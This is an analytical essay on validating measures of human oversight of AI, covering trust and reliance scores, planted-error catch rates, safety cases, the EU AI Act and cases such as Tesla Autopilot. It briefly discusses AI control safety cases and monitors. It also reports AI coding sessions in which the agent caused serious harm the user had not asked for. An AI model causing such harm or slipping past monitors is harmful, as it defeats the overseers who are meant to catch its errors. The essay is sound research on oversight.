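| Discriminant | They correlate much less with measures of other attributes, such as how much officers like the software |
| Known-groups | Experienced fraud investigators score higher than new recruits |
| Predictive | Scores in March predict how many missed errors auditors find in the same officers' files from April to September |
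| Incremental | The March scores improve that prediction even after the bank accounts for experience and override rates, which it already knows |

Known-groups predictions are often the easiest for a score to meet, as in the example of the chatbot that said the sky is brown. Incremental predictions are usually harder, and they matter most to whoever pays for the test, because planting errors to measure a catch rate isn't worthwhile if the rate only reproduces what years of experience already show.

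*Beyond AI Literacy* reports a small study of whether two scores helped predict performance on tasks done with AI, after accounting for earlier performance and one related skill. The 83 participants took a 20-item knowledge test about generative AI and completed a questionnaire on how well they thought they could use ChatGPT. The knowledge test was the better predictor, and the self-ratings added nothing detectable. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision before and after talking to an AI. Trust in the AI's competence was the only dimension of trust that helped predict the final decision after accounting for the first. The result was only just significant (p = .040), and the researchers had tested other dimensions too.

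Evidence that a trust score predicts reliance also depends on when trust is measured. *Adjust for Trust* compares the trust people report after one decision with whether they accept the AI's advice on the next. If the questionnaire comes after all the decisions, trust and reliance may correlate because people convinced themselves they trusted the AI after following it.

### Crossing attributes with methods

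Scores on two questionnaires can correlate because both measure the same attribute, or because some people give high ratings on any questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every score as a mixture of an attribute and the method used to measure it. Separating their effects requires measuring at least two attributes, each by at least two methods.

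Suppose the bank uses questionnaires to measure trust and reliance in 200 officers. It also measures trust by how much of a small bonus each officer bets on the AI's next recommendation being right, and reliance by the switch fraction. The invented results below show reliabilities in brackets and correlations elsewhere.

| | Trust, questionnaire | Reliance, questionnaire | Trust, behaviour | Reliance, behaviour |
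|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, questionnaire | (.90) | | | |
| Reliance, questionnaire | .65 | (.80) | | |
| Trust, behaviour | .30 | .20 | (.70) | |
| Reliance, behaviour | .15 | .25 | .45 | (.75) |

Campbell and Fiske apply four checks.

1. Different measures of the same attribute should correlate clearly above zero. Here they correlate .30 for trust and .25 for reliance, which is a modest pass.
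2. Those correlations should exceed the ones between different attributes measured by different methods, which are .15 and .20. They do, narrowly.
3. They should also exceed the correlations between different attributes measured by the same method, which are .65 and .45. They don't.
4. The attributes should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the bank uses. Checking this takes at least three attributes, because two give only one correlation per method.

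The trust questionnaire correlates only .15 with what officers do, so much of the .65 correlation between the questionnaires probably comes from the way people fill them in. A bank that had used only the questionnaires would have concluded from the .65 that officers who trust the AI rely on it more.

Campbell and Fiske found the same problem in real data. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated .64, which looked like evidence of a general attitude to authority. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by a checklist of traits, the correlations fell to .19 and .08. The interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated −.10.

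Tests of AI models have this problem too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that some benchmarks with the same format ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept did. One measure of social bias agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

How valid a measure of AI literacy appears can depend heavily on what it is compared with. *Beyond AI Literacy* reports that, in a sample of 514 adults, one knowledge test correlated .58 with another knowledge test but only .04 with self-rated literacy. Reporting only the .58 could overstate the convergent evidence, because the two tests are so similar that their correlation partly reflects reliability. The .04 correlation is between different methods, and it suggests that self-ratings measure something other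 than knowledge, perhaps confidence. Pooling three comparisons of knowledge tests with self-ratings gives a correlation of .055 (95% confidence interval −.047 to .156), though all three come from one research programme.

The matrix must also include measures of distinct attributes. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* classifies how often screeners follow the system's advice as a "trust behavior". If the bank did the same, its two behaviour columns would contain the same data, and no analysis could separate trust from reliance.

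### How noise shrinks a correlation

A weak correlation may simply mean that the scores are noisy. If the errors in two scores are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second).

Suppose the true correlation between officers' trust and their self-reliance is −.50. The trust scale has a reliability of .90, and an RSR based on seven informative cases has a reliability of .40. The bank will then observe a correlation of about −.50 × √(.90 × .40) = −.30. If the RSR were based on 42 informative cases and had a reliability of .80, the bank would observe about −.42.

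In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified 24 images of skin lesions, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong for five of them. Trust in the system explained 5.8% of the variance in how far they moved towards the advice, a correlation of about .24. The article also reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in RAIR and 21% in RSR. Its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, so the larger figures are probably correlations reported as percentages.

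The correlation with RSR is therefore about −.21, but each dermatologist had only two or three informative cases on average. If each case was as informative as in the bank example, the reliability of RSR was about .20, and a true correlation of −.50 would appear as −.21. Without an estimate of RSR's reliability, we can't tell from this study whether trust affects self-reliance strongly or hardly at all.

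Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula corrects for noise. In the bank's matrix, this raises the correlation between the two questionnaires from .65 to .77, and the correlations between different methods of measuring the same attribute from .30 to .38 and from .25 to .32. The third check still fails, so noise doesn't explain the failure. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend making this correction with a factor model that has several items for each combination of attribute and method, then testing the differences formally instead of judging them by eye.

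The corrected correlation describes the underlying attributes, but the bank has only the scores. A manager who selects officers using the seven-case RSR is relying on a correlation of −.30, whatever the true correlation is. The correction also depends on using the right reliability. Cronbach's alpha does not treat month-to-month changes as error, so a correction based on it is too small if those changes should count as error.

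Noise can also make discriminant evidence look better than it is. Two tests of exactly the same skill, each with a reliability of .40, will correlate at only .40. A developer could present that low correlation as proof that the tests measure different things. A low correlation is good discriminant evidence only if both scores are reliable enough that a high correlation was possible.

Experiments can provide discriminant evidence without relying on correlations. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an automated aid for identifying colours. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's dependence on the aid followed its accuracy, but their trust ratings did not differ between the groups. The students interviewed in *Do We Know What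 They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because asking an expert felt socially harder. Researchers could soon have better evidence on how trust and reliance relate, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected both subjective ratings and behavioural data.

### The offloading score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a new measure of reliance and report more validity evidence than most developers do, which makes it a good case to audit. It estimates how much of a person's work an AI tool has taken over:

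offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*,

where *n* is the number of steps the person took with the AI and *m* is the estimated number they would have needed without it.

The researchers developed it for programmers. Software records a programmer's screen, clicks and keystrokes, and language models turn the recording into a list of steps, such as "Modify CSS styles". A model then marks the steps that involved AI. Using what came before and after each marked step, it writes the steps an average programmer would have taken to reach the same point without AI. The instructions rule out steps as small as a keystroke or as large as writing a whole file. Replacing every AI-assisted step produces the simulated workflow, whose length is *m*.

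The *Offloading Score* web page gives an example in which a programmer accepts the AI's changes to make an app work on phones. The model replaces this step with nine, including finding the layout files, editing them, checking the result at several screen widths and running tests.

The offloading score has advantages over counting accepted and rejected advice. RAIR and RSR require the user's first answer and a known right answer, and a programmer who talks to an AI for an hour may have neither. The offloading score is also meant to distinguish a programmer who divided up the problem and checked each part from one who handed over the whole task, even if both end up with the same amount of AI-written code. Users can inspect the simulated steps and dispute them. A bank whose AI drafts entire credit reports would also need a measure of this kind.

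### Are the simulated steps right?

The score is only as accurate as *m*. Suppose a session has 20 steps, four of them AI-assisted. If the model replaces each of the four with six human steps, *m* is 40 and the score is 0.50. With three steps each, the score is 0.29, and with nine it is 0.62. The same session can therefore look like light or heavy reliance, depending on how finely the model divides the work.

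Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 participants to each judge five simulated replacements from their own sessions. Over 85% of the replacements counted as plausible, but this includes those rated a neutral 3 out of 5. Just over 60% received a 4 or 5. Participants were also judging whether the route was reasonable, and a reasonable route can still have twice as many steps as the person would have taken.

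A second check compared simulated workflows with recordings of people doing four short programming tasks. Descriptions of the simulated workflows were more similar to descriptions of real workflows for the same task than to descriptions of real workflows for other tasks, which shows that the model stays on topic. The same recordings could be used to test whether simulated and real workflows have similar numbers of steps, which would be more useful.

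The researchers then tested how the score responded when they replaced some AI-assisted steps in the recorded workflows with human ones. Replacing 5%, 10% and 20% of these steps lowered the average score by 6.9%, 9.0% and 12.9%. They take this as evidence that the score is sensitive to real reductions in AI use. But the replacements were the model's own simulated steps, so *n* rises towards *m* and the score has to fall, even if every simulated step is wrong. By this arithmetic, replacing a random 20% of the steps should lower the score by about 20%, not 12.9%. Rounding, chance or new estimates for the remaining steps might explain the gap, which the paper doesn't discuss.

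The average and spread of scores across the whole group hardly changed when the researchers used a smaller model, altered how much the model reasoned, or paraphrased a fifth of the steps. Both can stay the same even if individual programmers' scores change, so the result does not show that any one person's score is stable.

### Forty programmers and two time limits

In the main test, 40 experienced freelancers each built one of four small web apps with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four hours. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid score should be higher in the one-hour group.

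| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | .018 |
| Share of code attributed to AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | .072 |
| Self-rated mental workload | 3.63 | 3.56 | .881 |
| Share of steps that were AI-assisted | 16.4% | 9.7% | .03 |

The offloading score passed, with a higher average in the one-hour group for each of the four apps. Padmakumar and colleagues call this criterion validity, meaning agreement with an external standard. It is a known-groups result, because the time limit identifies a programmer's group but doesn't measure how much that programmer relied on AI. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) uses a similar experimental comparison to validate a trust scale but calls it construct validity. Readers can therefore ignore the label and look at what researchers compared.

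Padmakumar and colleagues also conclude that their offloading score is more sensitive than existing measures, because it differed significantly between the groups and the others did not. This doesn't follow, because one result can fall just below .05 and another just above it when the two measures perform almost equally well. The share of AI code, one of the existing measures, was nearly three times as high in the one-hour group. Its p-value implies a correlation of about .29 with the time limit, although the paper reports .17. The offloading score's correlation was .37. With 40 people, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −.02 to .55 for the share of AI code and from .07 to .61 for the offloading score. To show that one measure is more sensitive, the researchers would have to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two correlations.

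Workload is a weak comparison for the offloading score because a tight deadline can make work more demanding while help from an AI makes it less so, and the two effects may cancel out. The survey included a more suitable question, on how much of the thinking the programmer had done compared with the AI. Answers correlated .23 with the offloading score, which is weak convergent evidence, since the interval for 40 people includes zero. The score's correlation of −.37 with how much the project felt like the programmer's own work is stronger evidence. Trust correlated only −.07 with the score, but 35 of the 40 programmers rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5, so there was little variation for any measure to correlate with.

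The share of AI-assisted steps, in the last row of the table, poses a more serious challenge. The paper reports it as background, not as a rival measure, yet it also separates the groups. If every AI-assisted step stood for six human steps, the average shares in the table would correspond to offloading scores of about 0.45 and 0.33. The reported scores are 0.451 and 0.308. A simple count multiplied by a constant might therefore do nearly as well as the simulation. The simulation may still add information about individuals, which group averages can't show. The researchers could test whether the offloading score predicts anything that the share of AI-assisted steps does not.

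With more time, programmers may also have done more work without AI while using it about as much. The four-hour group averaged 18 AI-assisted steps and the one-hour group 17, but the four-hour group took 157 steps without AI compared with 132, perhaps because they had time to test and polish. The difference in total steps was not significant. If the pattern is real, it counts as lower reliance only if reliance means the share of work a person hands over, rather than the amount.

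There is some evidence that the groups also used the AI differently. Programmers with one hour reused its output directly in 25.6% of interactions, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours, and rejected it less often. This fits the prediction, but a language model assigned these labels too, and it agreed with human judges about 81% of the time.

The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of effort. Running a test and designing a database can each count as one step, and ten minutes of silent thought may not count at all. The method also replaces each AI-assisted step with at least one human step, so *m* can never be smaller than *n*. A programmer who spends 12 steps going back and forth with an AI on a task she could have done alone in two will still get a score of zero or more, so the score can't show that the tool made more work for her.

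Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the score against only one influence on reliance, with 40 people and only programming tasks. They also note that the simulated steps may be unrealistic, that the recording software may miss or misidentify steps, and that an average programmer may be a poor model for a particular one. The evidence so far supports using the score to compare groups of programmers in research, but not to rate individuals, and a bank would have to validate it again for loan work. The best next test would be to have the same people do matched tasks with and without AI, then compare the steps they actually saved with the score's estimate.

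### From reliance to over-reliance

A high offloading score is not necessarily bad, so Padmakumar and colleagues compared the scores with a measure of how well programmers understood their code. After the task, the programmers answered ten questions about how their app worked, such as how it stored its data, and a language model graded the answers against the code.

Across all 40 programmers, the correlation between offloading and understanding was −.145, too weak to distinguish from zero. The researchers then excluded the 30% who combined moderate or high offloading with good understanding. Among the rest, the correlation was −.440, and they used this group to set a threshold above which offloading counts as over-reliance.

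Removing people who score high on both measures will lower almost any correlation, even if the measures are unrelated. The researchers had a possible reason for treating these programmers separately, since some said they had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build. But they identified the group by looking at the outcome. A manager who has only the offloading score can't tell which programmers are in that group, so the threshold would wrongly flag some who understand their code well. The idea that using AI to learn protects understanding is worth testing with new participants who state their reasons for using the AI before anyone measures their understanding.

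### When serious harm is too rare to count

Code understanding is a stand-in for the outcome that matters, which is whether people let serious faults through. A study of 40 small apps is unlikely to produce any serious faults. Testing psychologists call the lack of a good outcome to predict the "criterion problem", and it is severe for oversight.

Suppose one loan decision in 10,000 causes serious harm that a good overseer would have prevented. An officer who reviews 200 recommendations a week will face about one such case a year, so her record is very weak evidence of her skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new procedure halves the rate of harm, the bank would need about 470,000 decisions under the old procedure and as many under the new one. Each set is roughly 47 years of one officer's work. A large bank could collect that many decisions, but few researchers could.

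Studies therefore use outcomes that happen more often. The number of errors an officer detects can rise both when the AI makes more errors and when she gets better at finding them, so auditors need to estimate how many errors there were to find. To do this, they need to check a random sample of the recommendations she accepted as well as the ones she overruled. They shouldn't know her score while checking, because it may influence what they count as an error. Two auditors should check some of the same files, because an unreliable outcome weakens a correlation just as an unreliable test does.

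A stand-in measure needs a plausible link to harm, and evidence of that link from a setting where harm, or something close to it, is common enough to count. Airport screeners' catch rates meet this standard reasonably well because of the covert tests, and clinicians' judgements of overridden drug alerts do too because of the data on patient harm. No such evidence exists yet for measures of code understanding. Researchers could start by planting a fault in each programmer's finished app and checking whether programmers who understood their code better were more likely to find it, after accounting for experience.

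A correlation with harm does not show that improving the stand-in will reduce harm. People who search for longer tend to find more rare targets, but forcing people to slow down does not seem to help. If the bank plans to reduce harm by improving the stand-in, it should test this directly, for example by training some officers to catch more planted errors and having auditors check whether those officers then let fewer real errors through than the others. It should repeat the test after it attaches bonuses or penalties to the score, because officers may then learn to spot planted errors without getting any better at finding real ones.

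## Using the scores in safety claims and legal compliance

The bank will eventually have to convince others that its oversight works. A regulator may ask for its compliance file, or the board may have to decide whether the AI can start recommending mortgages. The usual way to convince them is with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, and AI developers have begun to use them too.

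### From a catch rate to an acceptable risk

Suppose the AI makes 100,000 recommendations a year and 1% are wrong. The board will accept at most 200 wrong recommendations getting past the officers. In a test, officers stopped 34 of 40 planted errors, or 85%. The bank argues that they will therefore stop 850 of the 1,000 real errors, leaving 150, which is below the limit. The table shows what each step of this argument depends on.

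| Step | Evidence needed | What could be wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Officers stop 85% of planted errors | Enough planted errors, with undisputed right answers | The confidence interval goes down to 71%, which would leave 290 errors |
| They stop the same share of real errors | Audits of a random sample of accepted recommendations | Real errors are subtler and officers stop 60%, which leaves 400 |
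| Stopping an error prevents the harm | Records of what happened to each application afterwards | The back office also reverses one correct overrule in ten, which leaves 460 |
| The remaining harm is acceptable | A limit set in advance, with reasons, that also covers false refusals | Officers overrule 5% of sound recommendations, which adds 4,950 mistakes that nobody counted |

The bank would learn nothing about the last three rows even if it planted 10,000 errors. The second row is usually the weakest. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) makes the same step explicit for a hypothetical AI agent that might leak a company's data. Its argument depends on the claim that safeguards work at least as well in deployment as they did in the test.

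Companies often cite human review as a safeguard without measuring it. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by staff of AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, sets out a framework for validating AI agents in drug development. Its principles are sound. It requires a company to rate the risk of a use before counting any human review as a safeguard, then validate the review as part of the workflow. Review counts as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. For example, a person who sees only the final report may have no way to notice that the agent left out a data source at the start.

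The framework's worked examples don't go as far as its principles. In one, an agent analyses how common a disease is and how doctors treat it, and people approve the research question, the choice of patients, the analysis plan and the final report. The tests listed for this use cover the agent's statistics, tools and resistance to attack, but none checks whether the people at the four approval points would catch a planted error.

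Anthropic's case for replacing manual approval in Claude Code with an automated check includes more measurement and some evidence about harm. Anthropic had a model rate sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

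This goes beyond a catch rate, but users chose their own mode, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, serious harm would be slightly more common with the automated check (0.072% of all automated sessions, compared with 0.063% of all manual ones). The company is more careful about its 7% miss rate against synthetic attacks, which it warns readers not to take as the miss rate on real traffic. It still advises human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, but gives no catch rate for it.

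### When two safeguards miss the same things

A safety case often relies on several safeguards. If an automated check misses 11% of dangerous commands and a person misses 86%, multiplying the two rates gives the share that both miss, about 9.5%, only if their misses are independent. Anthropic published enough figures from the study of 1,053 testers to reconstruct the joint counts and check whether the misses were independent.

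| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If people and the check missed commands independently, both would miss 116 × 910 / 1,053, or about 100 commands, but both actually missed 110. People refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they did worse on the commands that the check missed. If every trial were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one study in 200. The evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands, and the company doesn't say how many different commands it used.

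Adding the human reviewer would raise the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, compared with 90.5% if the reviewer and the software missed commands independently. The likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software. The difference is small here because the testers caught so few commands anyway, but it can be much larger when a safety case relies on a reviewer who is good on average.

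The study also measured each safeguard separately. In real use, people who know that software has already checked a command may review it less carefully, or they may heed the software's warnings. The bank therefore has to test its safeguards together and count the errors that get past all of them.

Adding a second reviewer raises the same problem. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, distinguishes reviewers who work in sequence from reviewers who judge a case without seeing each other's decisions. Separate judgements stop the first reviewer from influencing the second, but they don't help if both officers use a screen that hides the applicant's debts.

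### What nuclear engineers learned about human error

Nuclear engineers have included human error in their risk calculations since the 1970s. A probabilistic risk assessment combines the frequency of events such as a burst pipe with the probability that each safeguard fails. Operators are one of the safeguards, so engineers must also estimate the probability that a crew will fail at a task such as isolating a leaking steam generator in time. This is called human reliability analysis (HRA).

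The best-known method, which Swain and Guttmann published in a 1983 handbook, starts from tables of basic error probabilities and adjusts them for conditions such as stress. It also adjusts for dependence between steps. If a person fails at a step with probability *N* when nothing has gone wrong before it, the probability that they fail after the previous step has failed is

- (1 + 19*N*) / 20 with low dependence,
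- (1 + 6*N*) / 7 with moderate dependence,
- (1 + *N*) / 2 with high dependence,
- 1 with complete dependence.

Swain and Guttmann wrote these formulas for people, but they give a rough idea of how much dependence matters in the coding example. The testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands overall. The high-dependence formula predicts that they would miss 93.2% of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, or 108, close to the actual 110. If a better reviewer missed only 20% of dangerous commands, 2.2% would get past both the reviewer and the check with independence, and 6.6%, three times as many, with high dependence.

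HRA also shows how to test such estimates. In the International HRA Empirical Study, whose lessons the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2014, teams of analysts used more than a dozen methods to predict how crews would handle simulated emergencies. The organisers compared the predictions with the performance of 14 real crews in a Norwegian simulator. Estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and no method did consistently well. The US HRA Empirical Study had several teams apply the same method, and their estimates also differed, so a probability from an established method can depend heavily on who calculated it.

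Even these studies could not check the small failure probabilities that matter most. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), so the result can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000. But they could show whether analysts knew which actions were hard and why.

The bank could copy this design with little extra work. Before a planted-error test, the managers writing the safety case would predict the catch rate for each kind of error. If their predictions are far off for the common kinds, the bank has little reason to trust their estimates for kinds too rare to test.

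### A hand on the steering wheel

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. To check that drivers were doing this, early versions, like several other manufacturers' systems, measured the turning force on the steering wheel. The sensor detected a hand on the wheel, and the design treated this as a sign that the driver was engaged.

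The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined a fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway. It concluded that force on the steering wheel is a poor substitute for measuring engagement, because driving is mainly a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The rule for acting on the measure was also lax. The driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, but the system detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. At one point it stayed on for almost six minutes without detecting them.

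Seven years after the crash, in December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, then reported on a review of 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla had hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Investigators could tell how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of those, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

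The most important finding for validation is that drivers were meeting Tesla's own criteria for engagement when they had these crashes. Because the regulator studied only crashes, it can't tell how often drivers passed the check while not paying attention. The regulator also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, since Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to police set off airbags. But the findings are enough to reject the claim that passing the check showed a driver was ready to take over.

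The recall made five changes to the software, including larger warnings, stricter checks in some situations and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had delivered the update to 98.8% of the recalled vehicles by January 2026, but this figure does not show whether the update works.

NHTSA had already raised doubts in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla about 20 crashes in updated vehicles. Without knowing how far those vehicles had driven, nobody can tell from 20 crashes whether the update reduced the risk. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update. The agency asked Tesla how it had validated the changes, including whether it had tested them on people, and whether it had predicted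 how many crashes they would prevent. A safety case should answer both questions before release.

More broadly, nobody has set a passing score. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that driver monitoring systems have no performance standards. A bank that treats an open file as proof of review is making the same mistake as Tesla, because an officer can open a file without reading it.

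### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act sets special rules for high-risk AI systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, so the bank's system would probably be covered. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to

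- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it,
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse its output,
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

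Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't say how a company should prove that oversight is effective. Its list mostly covers what overseers are able to do, so a company could argue that it complies by giving them the means to do those things. But it is hard to call oversight effective if overseers have all these means and still miss most errors.

The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). The omnibus also rewrote the Act's separate duty to support staff's AI literacy, and states that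 companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, are still preparing the one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) says it was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as a general, not sector-specific, document for organisations that put AI systems on the market. So a bank would probably still have to choose its own planted errors and pass marks.

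CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports the approval of EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act. It deals with quality management and touches on human oversight. To save time, the standards bodies can now skip the final vote on some AI standards if the public consultation goes well. They will then deal with comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the oversight standard takes this route, a researcher who comments that it lacks a test of overseers' performance might have to wait until the second edition for a change.

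The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews each published standard against the Act. Companies that follow the standard can be presumed to comply only after the EU's Official Journal lists it. The international guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was still a committee draft in 2025, and following it would not by itself create this presumption.

### Checklists and tests

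In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance checks to fall between simple checklists and empirical tests of how well overseers perform. The table applies both approaches to the bank. Its checklist items on training, over-reliance and the stop button follow the paper's examples, and its tests use measures described earlier.

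| Article 14 ability | Checklist item | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | The officer has completed training | She predicts which kinds of recommendation it gets wrong |
| Remain aware of over-reliance | Someone has told her about it | She keeps right answers when the AI's advice is wrong |
| Interpret the output | A manual explains the output | She names the fault in planted cases |
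| Override | The screen has an overrule button | Her overrules change the final decision |
| Stop the system | There is a stop button | She stops it safely in a timed drill |

Checklists are cheap to use and easy to compare across companies. But Langer and colleagues warn that an auditor may assume from a completed checklist that the oversight works. Auditors can also keep adding items, such as the skills an officer needs or the longest shift she may work, without the list ever becoming exhaustive.

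They object to empirical tests mainly because of the cost. Companies would need people who can design studies and interpret the results. Findings from one setting may not apply in another, a single study is often not enough, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests after an update or a change of staff. Small businesses would find this hardest. But without clear standards, companies could defend almost any arrangement as compliant after the fact.

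The number of planted errors the bank needs depends on what it wants to find out. Detecting a five-point fall in the catch rate takes about 900 under each version of the AI system, but far fewer are enough to expose very bad oversight. Suppose the bank plants one error each for 20 officers. There is a 95% chance that five or fewer will catch theirs if their true catch rate is 14%, but only a 2% chance if it is 50%. A small business could run this test in a week, and the result would be better evidence of oversight quality than a file of training certificates.

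Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by testing when a checklist gives an unclear result. Testing only then would miss the dangerous case, where the checklist gives a clear pass but officers miss most errors. It would be better to use checklists to catch missing essentials, such as a stop button, and to require at least a small test wherever mistakes could seriously harm people.

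### When the score becomes a target

Donald Campbell, who helped devise the matrix for separating attributes from methods, warned in the 1970s that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people distort it. After drivers learned that Autopilot checked for force on the steering wheel, a company sold a weight that imitated a hand. The regulator ordered the company to stop selling it in 2018.

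Override quotas would invite the same behaviour. Suppose a bank officer sees 200 recommendations a week, eight are wrong, and she overrules exactly those eight, for an override rate of 4%. If the bank requires a rate of at least 10% as evidence of real oversight, she has to overrule 12 sound recommendations as well. A maximum rate could make her accept wrong recommendations in a week with many errors. TechDispatch cites an audit of a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. This is a good reason to investigate, but a rule limiting agreement to 90% could force police to reject good advice.

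Targets for other parts of the job can also undermine oversight. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records with welfare recipients' reported income and sent people notices of debts they often didn't owe. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set targets for the number of notices, and many staff processed them without proper review. TechDispatch argues that staff had the power and knowledge to object, but that the targets gave them the wrong goal. An audit of their override button and training could therefore have found nothing wrong.

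The bank should keep planted-error results separate from bonuses for as long as it can, pair every catch rate with a false-refusal rate, and change the planted errors often. It should also check the results against audits the officers can't prepare for.

An organization can also use a score to shift blame onto the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the bank's file shows that an officer caught 70% of planted errors, while the branch average was 85%. If a wrongly refused applicant sues, the bank can point to the officer's score, even though she had 40 seconds per case and the screen left out half the applicant's income.

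TechDispatch recommends asking, after a failure, why the system and its procedures left the operator unable to stop it. The bank can prepare by recording the conditions officers worked under with every score, including the time per case, the information on the screen and what happened to officers who overruled the AI. If most officers in a branch score badly, the conditions are a more likely cause than carelessness.

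### How much evidence each decision needs

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* call for more precise scores when the consequences are greater, but don't set levels of evidence for measures of AI oversight. The levels below are inferred from that principle and from the rule that evidence must support the particular use of a score.

| Decision | What the score may be used to claim | Minimum evidence |
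|---|---|---|
| Exploratory study | People scored differently in this sample | A written definition, a check of the items or planted errors, reliability in the study's own data, and published counts |
| Product comparison | People oversee one product better than another | All of the above, plus random assignment, realistic users, many different cases, both catch and false-refusal rates, and a formula fixed in advance |
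| Release or compliance decision | Oversight keeps harm below a stated limit in this setting | All of the above, plus tests of the actual overseers with their actual tools, audits of real decisions, a count of errors that all safeguards miss, a justified limit, outside review, and new tests after relevant updates |

If the decision is about one person, such as whether an officer may work alone, that person's score also needs a reliability of at least 0.8, and the pass mark must fall outside the score's margin of error.

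Burugupalli and colleagues also scale evidence to risk. They rate an agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, then multiply the rating by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how opaque they are and how much they could affect patients. The disease analysis scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, just enough to count as high risk. Any system involved in direct patient care is rated at least "very high", however low its score, which is a useful safeguard. But the researchers call the numbers illustrative, and a rating of 8 does not mean twice as much autonomy as a rating of 4. Before using such a score to decide how much validation a system needs, a company should check that different assessors give the same system the same rating.

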